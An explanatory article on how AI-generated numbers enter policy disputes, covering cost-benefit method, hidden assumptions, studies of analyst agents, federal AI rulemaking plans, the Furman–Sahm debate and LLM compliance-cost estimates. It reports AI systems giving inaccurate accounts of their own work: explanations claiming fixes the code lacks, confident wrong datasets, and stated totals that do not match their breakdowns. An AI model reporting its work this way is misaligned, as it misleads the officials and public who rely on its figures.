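# AI-generated quantitative arguments in policy disputes and their hidden assumptions

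## What a quantitative policy argument is made of

A quantitative policy argument uses numbers to support or oppose a law, a rule or a public project. These numbers might include the probability of an accident, the number of people it would kill and the cost of preventing it. For decades such arguments came mostly from economists, engineers and government analysts. People now also ask for them from large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer requests in words, code or numbers. OpenAI's Deep Research is an agent, an LLM that also runs tools (here, web searches) and works in many steps. In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked it for a paper of five to ten pages on USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. Econlib's *The Limits of Deep Research* reproduces his request for "an actual assessment of the agency in net cost-benefit terms".

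Such an assessment is usually a cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected gains and losses, in money as far as possible. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Polarized Times* (Gould, 2023) traces how every US administration from the early 1980s on, Republican or Democratic, either ordered federal agencies to analyse rules this way or kept a predecessor's order in force. The method therefore has a standard sequence of steps, which an LLM's answer can follow.

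### From options to a net result

The analyst begins with the options, one of which is to do nothing. In its primer *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that oversees federal rules, tells agencies to compare their preferred option with at least one stricter and one looser alternative. The analyst then compares each option with a baseline, the best estimate of "what the world would be like absent the action". The baseline is a forecast. If factories would cut their emissions by a third over the next decade anyway, the analyst doesn't count that cut as a benefit of a new rule.

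Next come the effects: illnesses avoided, hours lost to paperwork, equipment bought. Many of them may or may not happen, so the analyst weights each possible outcome by its probability. If the outcomes are worth x₁, x₂ and so on, and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected value is

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A town with a 1% chance each year of a $50 million flood has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. This figure is an average over many years or many similar towns, not the amount the town loses in any single year. The estimate is only as reliable as its probabilities, which vary greatly in quality. Gould writes that experts project some kinds of events well but find it exceptionally hard to estimate how often financial crises, pandemics or terrorist attacks will happen and how much damage they will do.

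The analyst gives each effect a price so that effects of different kinds can be added. The price is usually based on what people would pay, estimated from purchases, such as how much more buyers spend on a car with better safety features, or from surveys when no market exists. For deaths, the price is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the money value of small reductions in the risk of death, added up until they amount to one expected death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Economists and philosophers dispute both the figure and the idea behind it, but most analyses of safety rules need a VSL.

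Costs often fall early and benefits late. Analysts bring them to a common date by discounting, which shrinks a future sum by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. With a yearly discount rate r, a stream of net benefits X₁, X₂ and so on, arriving after one year, two years and so on, has the present value

PV = X₁/(1 + r) + X₂/(1 + r)² + … + Xₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

The discount rate matters most for distant effects. A benefit of $1 million that arrives in thirty years has a present value of about $412,000 at 3% and about $131,000 at 7%.

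A policy's net benefit is its benefits minus its costs, and the decision rule is to choose the option with the highest net benefit. In Gould's example, a regulation with net benefits of $300 million a year is better than one with $200 million, as long as every important effect has been given a dollar value. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs states this condition more strongly, warning that when important effects are hard to measure, the net figure alone "may be incomplete and misleading".

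### The plant memo

Suppose people are disputing whether a chemical plant should have to install a fourth safeguard against a toxic release, and someone asks an LLM whether the safeguard is worth its cost. The answer, the plant memo, uses the following figures. The plant needs its three existing safeguards twice a year, and each fails 5% of the time it is needed. If all three fail, the release kills 20 people, and the memo uses a round $10 million as the value of a life. The fourth safeguard would cost $4 million a year and stop 95% of the releases that get past the other three.

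| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year with three safeguards | 2 × 0.05³ | 0.00025 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00025 × 20 | 0.005 |
| Expected loss per year | 0.005 × $10 million | $50,000 |
| Yearly benefit of the fourth safeguard | 0.95 × $50,000 | $47,500 |
| Yearly net benefit | $47,500 − $4,000,000 | −$3,952,500 |

On these numbers, the plant can expect one release in 4,000 years, and the fourth safeguard costs about 84 times as much as its expected benefit, so the memo recommends against it. Discounting would not change the recommendation, because the cost and the benefit are the same every year and a discount rate reduces both by the same proportion. The arithmetic is correct and easy to check with a calculator.

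### What the model does with the request

The request for a memo like this can be a single sentence, leaving the rest to the model. The model chooses which quantities to estimate and how to combine them. It takes some inputs from the request, some from documents it finds and some from its training. It does the arithmetic, either in the text or by writing and running a short program. It then writes the prose that explains the result and makes a recommendation.

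Arithmetic is the easiest of these to check, and recent agents do well on work with a checkable answer. Nesta, a British research foundation, turned some of its past projects into tests for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nesta's *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* reports that every run joined messy administrative spreadsheets into one consistent dataset, and every run beat the foundation's human benchmark at building a classification model. The testers then used spreadsheets in which the reporting method had changed partway through the series. When they told Claude Code only to deal with such changes "as appropriate", no run produced figures that were comparable before and after the change. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt gave the year of the change, and all succeeded when it explained what had changed.

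In another of these tests, the choice of structure depended on the programming language. Asked to estimate how the features of a survey affected responses, the agent reported effects for individuals whenever it worked in R and effects for the whole population when it worked in Python. Either is defensible, but Nesta attributes the choice to which software packages are popular in each language rather than to the research question. Nesta gives few details of its test design, and it tested only one company's models. It first ran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no visible shift when it repeated them on the later Fable 5.

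*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether models estimate the right quantity. Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment programmes. In the child-welfare case, an agency wants to know which children would come to harm if it took no action. But its records include children it helped, some of whom did well because of the help. A program that learns from all the records will mark such children as low-risk. Under certain assumptions, a simple fix is to learn only from the cases in which the agency did not step in.

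Without a hint in the prompt, no answer from the six earlier models dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or health care settings. Among five newer models, 23% of the child-welfare answers and 2% of the health care answers did. In the employment setting, the share rose from 20% for the earlier models to 78% for the newer ones. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the programs were right. The models could therefore do the work, but often didn't when the question only implied the need for it. These were prediction tasks, not cost-benefit analyses, but the quantity the models missed, what would happen without the intervention, is what a cost-benefit analyst calls the baseline.

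The explanations were also an unreliable guide to the code. Zhang and Coston found that in 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not adequately address it. Some of those answers included an honest disclosure that they predicted outcomes under the agency's past practice, but this still left the agency with the wrong number. A reader who saw the caveat might well assume that the code had corrected for the problem.

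### Four kinds of hidden assumption

Every analysis rests on assumptions, and a memo that listed them all would be unreadable. Problems come from hidden assumptions, which are choices that affect the result but that the reader isn't told about or is unlikely to notice. Even a stated number can hide an assumption, because a reader who sees only "5%" can't tell whether it came from maintenance records or a guess. Sorting these assumptions by where they enter the calculation is useful because each place needs a different kind of check.

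**Inputs** are the factual numbers the argument starts from. In the plant memo, they are the 5% failure rate, the two occasions a year, the 20 deaths, the $4 million and the 95%. An input is right or wrong, at least in principle, and evidence can correct it.

**Structure** is the way the numbers combine. The memo multiplies 0.05 by itself three times, which suits safeguards that fail independently but not common-cause failure, in which several fail at once for a shared reason. This choice does not appear in any of the memo's figures. Structural choices can change a result as much as any input can. When Nesta had its agent redo an earlier study of a policy's effect, differences in modelling changed the headline estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions. In some runs the agent raised concerns, but it never reached that conclusion.

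**Scope** is what the analysis counts: which options, which effects, which people, over how long. The plant memo counts deaths and the cost of the safeguard. Scope is hard to check from the text alone, because readers can't tell whether an omitted item was rejected or never considered. Omissions were at issue in the argument over Cowen's USAID paper. The economist David Henderson, writing in Econlib, objected that the paper left out the allegation that USAID money had helped to overthrow governments (he did not know whether it was true) and misuses of money that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had publicised. He wondered whether the instruction to "look past the rhetoric" had led the tool to drop any criticism that its supporters had stated with passion. A reader, Daniel Kuehn, replied that a good analysis ought to leave out unreliable claims, and that one of the publicised grants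 had come from the State Department, not USAID. Both points are reasonable, but readers can't tell which applies from a finished paper with no record of what its author discarded.

**Values** are the weights that turn effects into a single total. The $10 million per life is one, and so is the unstated decision to count a dollar of the plant's money the same as anyone else's. Better data can inform these weights but cannot settle them, so two people may agree on every fact about the plant and still disagree about the fourth safeguard.

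These parts overlap somewhat. A discount rate is partly a fact about interest rates and partly a judgment about what people today owe future generations. The figure "20 deaths" is an input, but including it also reflects a decision to count deaths and leave out injuries.

### What changes when a model is the author

These problems predate AI. Republicans and Democrats disagree about which discount rate to use, whether to count effects outside the United States and whether it matters who gains and who loses. Gould argues that each party has reason to favour the approach that makes its own policies look better. The White House budget office rewrote its main manual, Circular A-4, in 2023, then rescinded the new version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. Federal analysts also leave gaps because they lack data. The National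 Science and Technology Council's *Advancing the Frontiers of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023) lists effects that agencies struggle to measure or price, including non-fatal illness, damage to ecosystems and low-probability catastrophes. An LLM that reproduced the best official practice would also reproduce these disputes and gaps.

One difference is speed. Preparing a cost-benefit analysis takes so much staff time that, according to Gould, requiring one slows down rulemaking. An LLM can draft a document in the same format in minutes. This helps small charities and town councils that could never have paid for an analysis. It also lets a requester, the person or body that asks for the analysis, commission ten versions in an afternoon and publish the one they prefer.

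Prose is another part of a quantitative policy argument. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models (2026)*, a set of guidelines for policymakers, describes drafting as perhaps what LLMs currently do best in policy work and lists fluent first drafts among their uses. Fluency used to be weak evidence of effort, since a person who had written twenty clear pages on chemical safeguards had probably spent some weeks on the subject. It is no longer evidence of effort when an LLM does the writing, because an LLM can present a guessed failure rate as fluently as a measured one. The failed runs on Nesta's altered spreadsheets all returned what the foundation called a "clean, confident, wrong dataset".

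There may also be no one who can answer for an AI-generated figure. An engineer who wrote "5%" can say where the figure came from, defend it at a hearing and lose some reputation if it proves to be invented. A model asked about the same figure will write a new justification, which may be unrelated to how it produced the number. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a similar worry in science, a "responsibility gap" in which no identifiable person answers for an error. Naming a human author only partly closes the gap. In a randomised study at Anthropic by Herdağdelen and colleagues, which Zhang and Coston cite, expert analysts worked with agents that had been randomly instructed to prefer one method over another. The experts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices, and in 92% of those about which outcome to measure.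 Because the preferences were random, such high agreement is hard to attribute to the experts' own judgment. An analyst in that position could be questioned about a choice that the agent might in effect have made.

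## How AI-made numbers reach public debate

A figure from an LLM usually reaches the public through a person or an institution. A civil servant copies it into a draft rule, a consultant puts it in a client's report, or an economist posts it on a website. Think tanks have published AI-made estimates of what proposed laws would cost, and expert witnesses have brought AI output into court. Most people see the figure under a person's or an institution's name and judge it partly by that name.

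### Government rulemaking

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Gemini, Google's LLM, could write federal regulations. The investigative newsroom ProPublica disclosed the plan a month later, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One staffer said it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

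The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues in January that Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. According to meeting notes, he said "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ" and "We want good enough." The goal was to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, in 30 days.

ProPublica reports no cost or savings figures from Gemini, and the one AI-drafted rule it mentions, for the Federal Aviation Administration, was still unpublished. The case is evidence only that officials planned to use an LLM for the kind of document in which such figures appear. Still, a major rule goes to the White House office with an analysis of its costs and benefits, and on Zerzan's schedule whoever writes that analysis has at most the same 30 days. One staffer also remembered the presenter calling most of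 what goes into the preambles of the department's rules "word salad". An outsider would look for the assumptions in the preamble, where an agency gives its reasons and usually summarizes the costs and benefits.

The presenter showed little concern about false statements in the drafts, since the department's staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". Proofreading can catch a wrong citation or a misplaced decimal point, but it is less likely to catch a missing option or an unsuitable baseline, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The department also had fewer people to proofread, having lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the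 tools with a lot of scepticism, because producing many words is not the same as making a good decision.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, proposed using an AI tool to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked presentation that The Washington Post reported on in July 2025. The tool would review about 200,000 rules to find those that no statute required. ProPublica reported that, according to the same slides, it would also draft the repeal documents for attorneys to edit.

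The proposal's slides did include a savings figure, which the Post reported as trillions of dollars from lower compliance costs, a smaller federal budget and new outside investment. This was a projection in a presentation promoting the tool. It had no published calculation behind it, and there is no good reason to think the tool produced it. It also covers less than a cost-benefit analysis would. Whether a statute requires a rule has no bearing on whether the rule does more good than harm, and savings in compliance costs have to be weighed against the benefits lost. If a regulator repealed a rule requiring the plant memo's fourth safeguard, the plant would save $4 million a year. A tally of compliance savings would record the same $4 million whether the safeguard had been preventing one death every two centuries or one every year.

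It is uncertain how far these plans have spread. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) treats the Transportation Department's project as part of a wider federal effort to speed up rulemaking with LLMs. But four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and one of them dismissed the department's claim to be leading the way as marketing. Attention has since turned to whether agencies can defend what they produce with AI. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI would make agency decisions harder to explain. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn agency actions linked to AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*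 (SEJ, 2026).

### Economic advice

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, openly publishes AI-made analysis on his site, Econvitals, which went live on 23 October 2026. The site summarises new economic data and tracks how each Federal Reserve official's views on interest rates have changed. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reported for Axios that Furman built it in his spare time with a lot of help from Claude, some cross-checking by OpenAI's Codex and a little help from research assistants. Irwin estimates that number-crunching on this scale used to take thousands of hours of work and a seven-figure budget.

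Furman then applied the lesson to the CEA, a body of about 35 people that gives the president economic advice. Given a choice between today's AI systems and 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward them, he told Irwin, "I would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". He said people would still have to attend meetings and talk to Congress and the press, but that this was a fraction of the work, and he thought machines were faster and more reliable at the rest. With agents to check the facts, he said, the output is "completely reliable", and he blamed talk of invented facts on outdated or incompetent use.

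Replies came quickly, many from people who had done such work, and Irwin (2026) collected several in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, wrote that its work is tailored to very busy people. They want to know what a jobs report means for markets, but even more how it fits the administration's agenda and the president's trip to Iowa that day. That takes an ability to read the room, which he thinks AI lacks and probably always will. He may be right about the job, but his point is better evidence that a White House finds human economists useful than that their numbers are more trustworthy, because fitting a number to the president's agenda is one of the ways analysis goes wrong.

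Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who had worked at the CEA under Furman, asked where future senior economists would come from. Members of Furman's staff had gone on to found a budget research centre at Yale, run economic policy at the Treasury and serve in later administrations. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA in Trump's first term and is now chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, doubted that AI would reduce the number of economists. He had built AI tools at two federal offices, where research became better and quicker, demand for it rose, and the offices needed more economists. If his experience is typical, the number of analyses in circulation will grow faster than the number of people able to check them, though two offices are weak evidence for a forecast.

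Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, called it "very, very empowering" that a senior person with an idea no longer has to depend on anyone. Depending on other people is slow, but it also gives someone else a chance to check the spreadsheet before the public sees it.

Furman (2026) replied on 1 November in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He regrets choosing such a provocative example but makes a larger claim, that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the CEA did when he ran it. He insists that his argument is about tasks, not talent or seniority. As a junior staffer under President Clinton he tracked data, wrote short memos and helped with speeches, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that. A CEA chair mostly briefs the president, testifies and argues with other economists, which AI can't do. For the same reason he thinks junior staff at the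 National Economic Council, a more political White House office that runs meetings and builds coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at the CEA. The ten people remaining at the CEA would talk constantly with economists inside and outside government, partly so that others could challenge their ideas. He considers what the CEA should do in future a more important question than how to reproduce what it used to do.

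Sahm's fullest reply was a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised on 5 November in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argues that Furman puts the tasks before the mission. Congress created the CEA in 1946 to give the president objective economic advice, and Sahm thinks the most important part of that is stopping bad ideas. Her example is the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, who used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was a memo he wrote as a CEA staffer in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. She writes that AI models, unlike people, tend not to point out bad ideas.

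Sahm attributes objections to people's distance from the president or from the economics profession. The president appoints the chair and the other members of the council partly because they share his outlook. Many staff economists are on leave from a university or on loan from the Federal Reserve or another agency, so they have less to lose by objecting, and in Sahm's experience they object more often. Junior staff haven't yet absorbed all of the profession's doctrines, and she found them the best at noticing that something was wrong. They rarely write a memo like Arrow's. More often, a senior colleague notices their puzzled look and realizes that a project needs more thought.

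Sahm also describes a question that nobody had the answer to. A Federal Reserve survey had found that nearly half of Americans couldn't find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something, and a magazine writer had described himself as one of them. The president wanted to know how that could still be true seven years into a recovery. The staff went through every dataset they could find, wrote several memos and went back to the president and his senior aides more than once. Sahm writes that AI would have sped up the data work but couldn't have written a better answer, because no answer existed yet and the team had to work one out together. She thinks AI could free up time and serve as one more check, and she still regrets an error she made in a hurry, because people read a mistake by the CEA as political spin. She concludes that the design of junior jobs is a choice that AI's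 capabilities don't determine.

After Furman's reply, the $400 story seems the weaker of the two arguments. It assumes that AI can only retrieve answers that someone already has, whereas Furman claims that AI now does increasingly sophisticated economic reasoning. The argument from distance is harder to answer because Furman's skeleton staff would keep the political appointees, who by Sahm's account have the most reason to go along with the president, and lose many of the people on loan, who have the least. Furman expects outsiders to challenge the staff's work, but they would see only the drafts shared with them.

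Sahm's claim that models don't object is empirical, and her evidence for it is mostly her experience of people. The claim fits Nesta's agent, which at most raised concerns about an unsuitable method. Furman could reply that a user can tell a model to look for flaws, or set a second model to referee the first. That would help a requester who wants to hear objections, but one who likes the idea can leave the instruction out. By contrast, Sahm describes Arrow as working in a building where people routinely objected to things.

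Furman's own system, Paperwright, turns a short prompt into an economics paper, and it also shows how little the requester now has to contribute. On the morning of a podcast interview (Furman 2026, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*), he typed one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum wage increase. The system produced 90 pages in three hours, while he taught a class and had lunch. According to the interviewer, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, a user can enter a single word, and the system then picks the question, finds the data, runs the analysis and sends the paper to its own referees. So even if every fact in such a paper is right, the system may have chosen what to estimate, what to compare it with and what to leave out. Wallsten asked how anyone will decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can produce competent-looking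 ones overnight.

### When no one knows whether a model was involved

Furman labels his AI-written papers, but many people who use a model's figures don't disclose the source, and the figures themselves don't reveal it. Software that detects AI-written text analyzes the prose, so it can miss a document in which a person wrote every sentence but took the numbers from a model, and it can flag one in which a model only polished a careful analyst's English. Many documents mix human and AI work, and their writers might struggle to say which choices were their own.

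Outsiders tend to discover the use of AI by accident, often through a mistake in the report. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed for the first time that it had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed. If the references had been real, Deloitte might never have disclosed this. Better models invent fewer references, which makes AI use harder to detect this way.

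When the United States announced new tariffs on 2 April 2025, people suspected from the numbers alone that a chatbot had been used to produce them. President Trump displayed a table of what he called the tariffs that other countries charged the United States, each next to a new American tariff about half as large. The writer James Surowiecki noticed that each supposed foreign tariff was really the US trade deficit in goods with that country divided by US imports from it. For Indonesia, a deficit of $17.9 billion divided by imports of about $28 billion gives 64%, the figure in the table. The new tariff on Indonesia was 32%.

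The Office of the US Trade Representative published a formula that looks more elaborate. Let m be imports from a country and x exports to it. Raising the tariff by Δτ raises the price of imports by φ × Δτ, where φ is the share of the tariff that shows up in the price. Each 1% rise in price cuts imports by ε per cent. Imports therefore fall by ε × φ × Δτ × m, and setting that fall equal to the deficit, m − x, gives

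Δτ = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

The office set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied a minimum of 10%.

Within hours, people were reporting that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, when asked for an easy way to set tariffs to even out trade deficits, suggested much the same calculation. Many concluded that the White House had used a chatbot. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the method is simple enough for a model to suggest in reply to a one-line question. It is poor evidence about who wrote the formula, because the chatbots would probably have given the same answer whether or not the White House had used one. The people asking had also supplied the aim of closing the deficit with each country, and given that aim, dividing the deficit by imports is about the first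 thing a hurried person would try too. A White House official credited the calculation to the CEA, but someone there could have asked a chatbot.

Critics' objections to the tariff formula hold whether an official, a model or both wrote it. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the trade office had cited, objected to one input, φ, which his findings put at about 0.95, nearly four times the office's value. That change would lower Indonesia's 64% to about 17%, and half of that is below the 10% minimum. The formula's structure assumes that exports stay the same, so no country retaliates, and its scope includes goods but not services, in which the United States runs a surplus. It also assumes that trade with each country ought to balance, which many economists reject. Knowing who wrote the formula matters more for deciding how closely to check it and whom to question.

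### Why such numbers persuade

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that AI persuades people in large part by making many factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it, and the researchers compared them with a control group. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models tailored arguments to the individual. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

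Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and giving it instructions increased the effect by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person made much less difference. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in how much people changed their views.

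Accuracy got worse in the same conditions. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the models moved opinion by about 16 points on average and made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the experiments. At five minutes per claim, a listener would need almost two hours to check one conversation.

These results don't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use more facts may change an argument in other ways, such as its length or confidence. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, came closer to isolating the effect of facts. They had LLMs argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and a model became much less persuasive when they forbade it to use facts and evidence. Neither team tested cost-benefit analyses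 or separated numbers from other factual claims. Participants also heard no opponent dispute the model's claims, whereas a town council usually would.

Precision may also make a figure seem more certain than it is. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is more confident. That is reasonable when people round off whatever they are unsure about, but the result of a calculation stays unrounded unless someone rounds it. The plant memo puts the yearly net benefit at −$3,952,500, and the last few digits are there only because the multiplication produced them.

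The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, and today's agents may well make far fewer false claims with the fact-checking that Furman describes. That would remove one danger, but it would help less with the plant memo. A fact-checker could confirm the memo's 5% failure rate, the $4 million and all the arithmetic without checking whether the three safeguards share a power supply.

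## A documented case: AI estimates of what AI laws would cost

In 2025 Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used LLMs to estimate what proposed AI rules would cost the organisations they covered. The estimates were part of his case against the bills he studied, but he named the models, posted the chats and spreadsheets, and pointed out some of the errors, so readers can trace his figures from a chatbot's guess at working hours to a total in the trillions of dollars. This is rarely possible with AI-generated numbers.

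### The March 2025 comparison

Rinehart began by complaining that official estimates of compliance costs are unreliable. For AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours of work a rule would require. He chose three requirements for which he could also find or calculate an official figure.

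Two came from new regulations under California's main privacy law. One requires businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and the other requires them to tell people about automated decisions and let people opt out. The third was a federal proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to make companies with very advanced AI models or computing clusters report to the government every quarter.

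| Requirement | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart wrote that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". For the first year, that is true of Claude's estimates. Grok's were also higher, but only by 14% for the federal rule. ChatGPT's were not higher overall. Its range for risk assessments includes the official 120 hours, its range for automated decisions starts at a third of the official minimum and ends inside the official range, and its federal figure is 16% below the government's. Someone who asked only ChatGPT might have concluded that officials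 were, if anything, overestimating the first-year work for two of the three rules.

The summary is more accurate for later years, when all three models expected more work under the California rules than the state did. But the state didn't estimate those years separately. The economists who wrote its assessment assumed that each later year would cost 15–30% of the first, and applying that range to 120 hours gives 18–36 hours. The comparison is therefore between a chatbot's guess and a rule of thumb, and it can't show which is wrong. Claude and Grok gave similar answers about risk assessments, but models trained on much the same text can easily share an error.

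The federal benchmark of 333 hours per company is also uncertain, because it depends on how many companies the rule would cover. The Bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart divided the total by 15. If the rule covered five companies, the same total would work out to 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's 1,140.

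The gap grew when Rinehart converted hours into dollars. He wrote that Claude's and Grok's hour estimates for risk assessments implied costs of $47.3–74.1 billion over ten years, 10 times California's $4.4–7 billion. But California had averaged three scenarios, in which the rule applied to a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses, while the models' total covers all of them. Rinehart disliked the averaging and also published the official figure with every business included, $7.6–12 billion, which is about a sixth of the models' total.

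### New York's RAISE Act

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, June 2025) applied a similar method to the RAISE Act, a New York bill aimed at developers of AI models that cost $100 million or more to train. The AI-generated estimates of compliance time ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

He took this spread as a sign of "just how unpredictable this legislation could prove in practice", but it could just as well mean that the models' estimates were unreliable. In March, Rinehart had treated agreement among models as evidence against the official figures. Now he treated disagreement among them as evidence against the bill, and the exercise isn't much of a test if both results count against regulation.

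Claude's answer, published as the *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, also contains an arithmetic error. It divides the work into eight parts, such as writing safety protocols, arranging audits and protecting whistleblowers. The parts add up to 1,900–2,600 hours in the first year, but the stated total is 2,100–2,800. For later years they add up to 800–1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200–1,600. The top of Rinehart's published range is also 1,600 hours, which is 43% more than the 1,115 hours in Claude's breakdown.

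Rinehart described the first-year work as "effectively requiring a full-time employee". Even at $150 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $420,000, less than half a percent of the $100 million that a covered company spends on training a single model. The hours alone are therefore weak evidence that the bill would have been a heavy burden. It may still have been a bad bill, and Rinehart had other arguments against it, including that safety measures inside a model do little to stop a determined criminal.

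### AB 1018, from hours to trillions

The largest figures are for AB 1018, a California bill on automated decision systems, software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used in decisions about people. The bill covered decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and much else. Developers would have had to assess the effects of the systems they built and, from 2030, submit to outside audits. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use the systems, would have had to notify people and let them correct errors and appeal.

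Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, followed the usual recipe for a compliance estimate:

total cost = hours per firm × hourly wage × number of firms

with the cost per firm projected over ten years before the last multiplication.

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each read the bill and estimated how many hours of work it would require. Claude's estimate was the highest overall, and Gemini's figures were less than half of ChatGPT's. Three of the models estimated more work for developers than for deployers, and Grok estimated the opposite. Gemini gave no figure for the years with audits, because the time needed was "highly variable". Grok's estimate assumed that each firm runs two systems, so Rinehart adjusted its hours to one. That made the estimates comparable, but it also built in the assumption that each firm runs one system, when a hospital group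 may run dozens and a small shop none.

**Wages.** Rinehart let each model choose its own hourly rates.

| Model | Hourly rate | Kinds of business it listed as covered |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About $120 (60% of hours at $100, 40% at $150) | 65 |
| Claude | About $85–110 | 92 |
| Gemini | $150–250 | 19 |
| Grok | About $70 | 30 |

Gemini combined the fewest hours with the highest wage, so its yearly costs look closer to the other models' than its hours do. Grok gave the clearest breakdown: 40% of the time at $80 an hour, 30% at $70, 20% at $115 and 10% at $35. The average is

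0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 115 + 0.1 × 35 = $79.50

The cost calculation used $70 for some of the work and $65 for the rest. Rinehart told readers about the mismatch, which lowers Grok's costs by 12–18%. That effect is small compared with the differences between models, but the mismatch shows that a detailed breakdown can accompany a result that wasn't calculated from it.

Multiplying hours by wages gave a first-year cost per developer of up to $132,000 on Claude's figures, the highest of any model, and $27,000 to $105,000 on Gemini's. Rinehart then projected the costs per firm over ten years and discounted them to a present value. The results varied 13.4-fold, from $620,000 for a deployer on Gemini's figures to $8.3 million for a developer on Claude's. He wrote that most of the estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million.

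These totals are too large for the yearly costs behind them. Even at $264,000 a year, twice Claude's highest first-year figure, a developer would pay $2.6 million over ten years before discounting, less than a third of $8.3 million.

The March totals have the same problem, and there the cause is easier to find. California put the cost of risk assessments at about $207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year. That makes $486–765 million over ten years, and discounting can only reduce it. Rinehart's figure was $4.4–7 billion. At his 2% discount rate, ten yearly payments of $1, the first due immediately, have a present value of $9.16. Multiplying the ten-year sums by this factor gives, in millions of dollars,

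(207 + 9 × 31) × 9.16 ≈ 4,450

(207 + 9 × 62) × 9.16 ≈ 7,010

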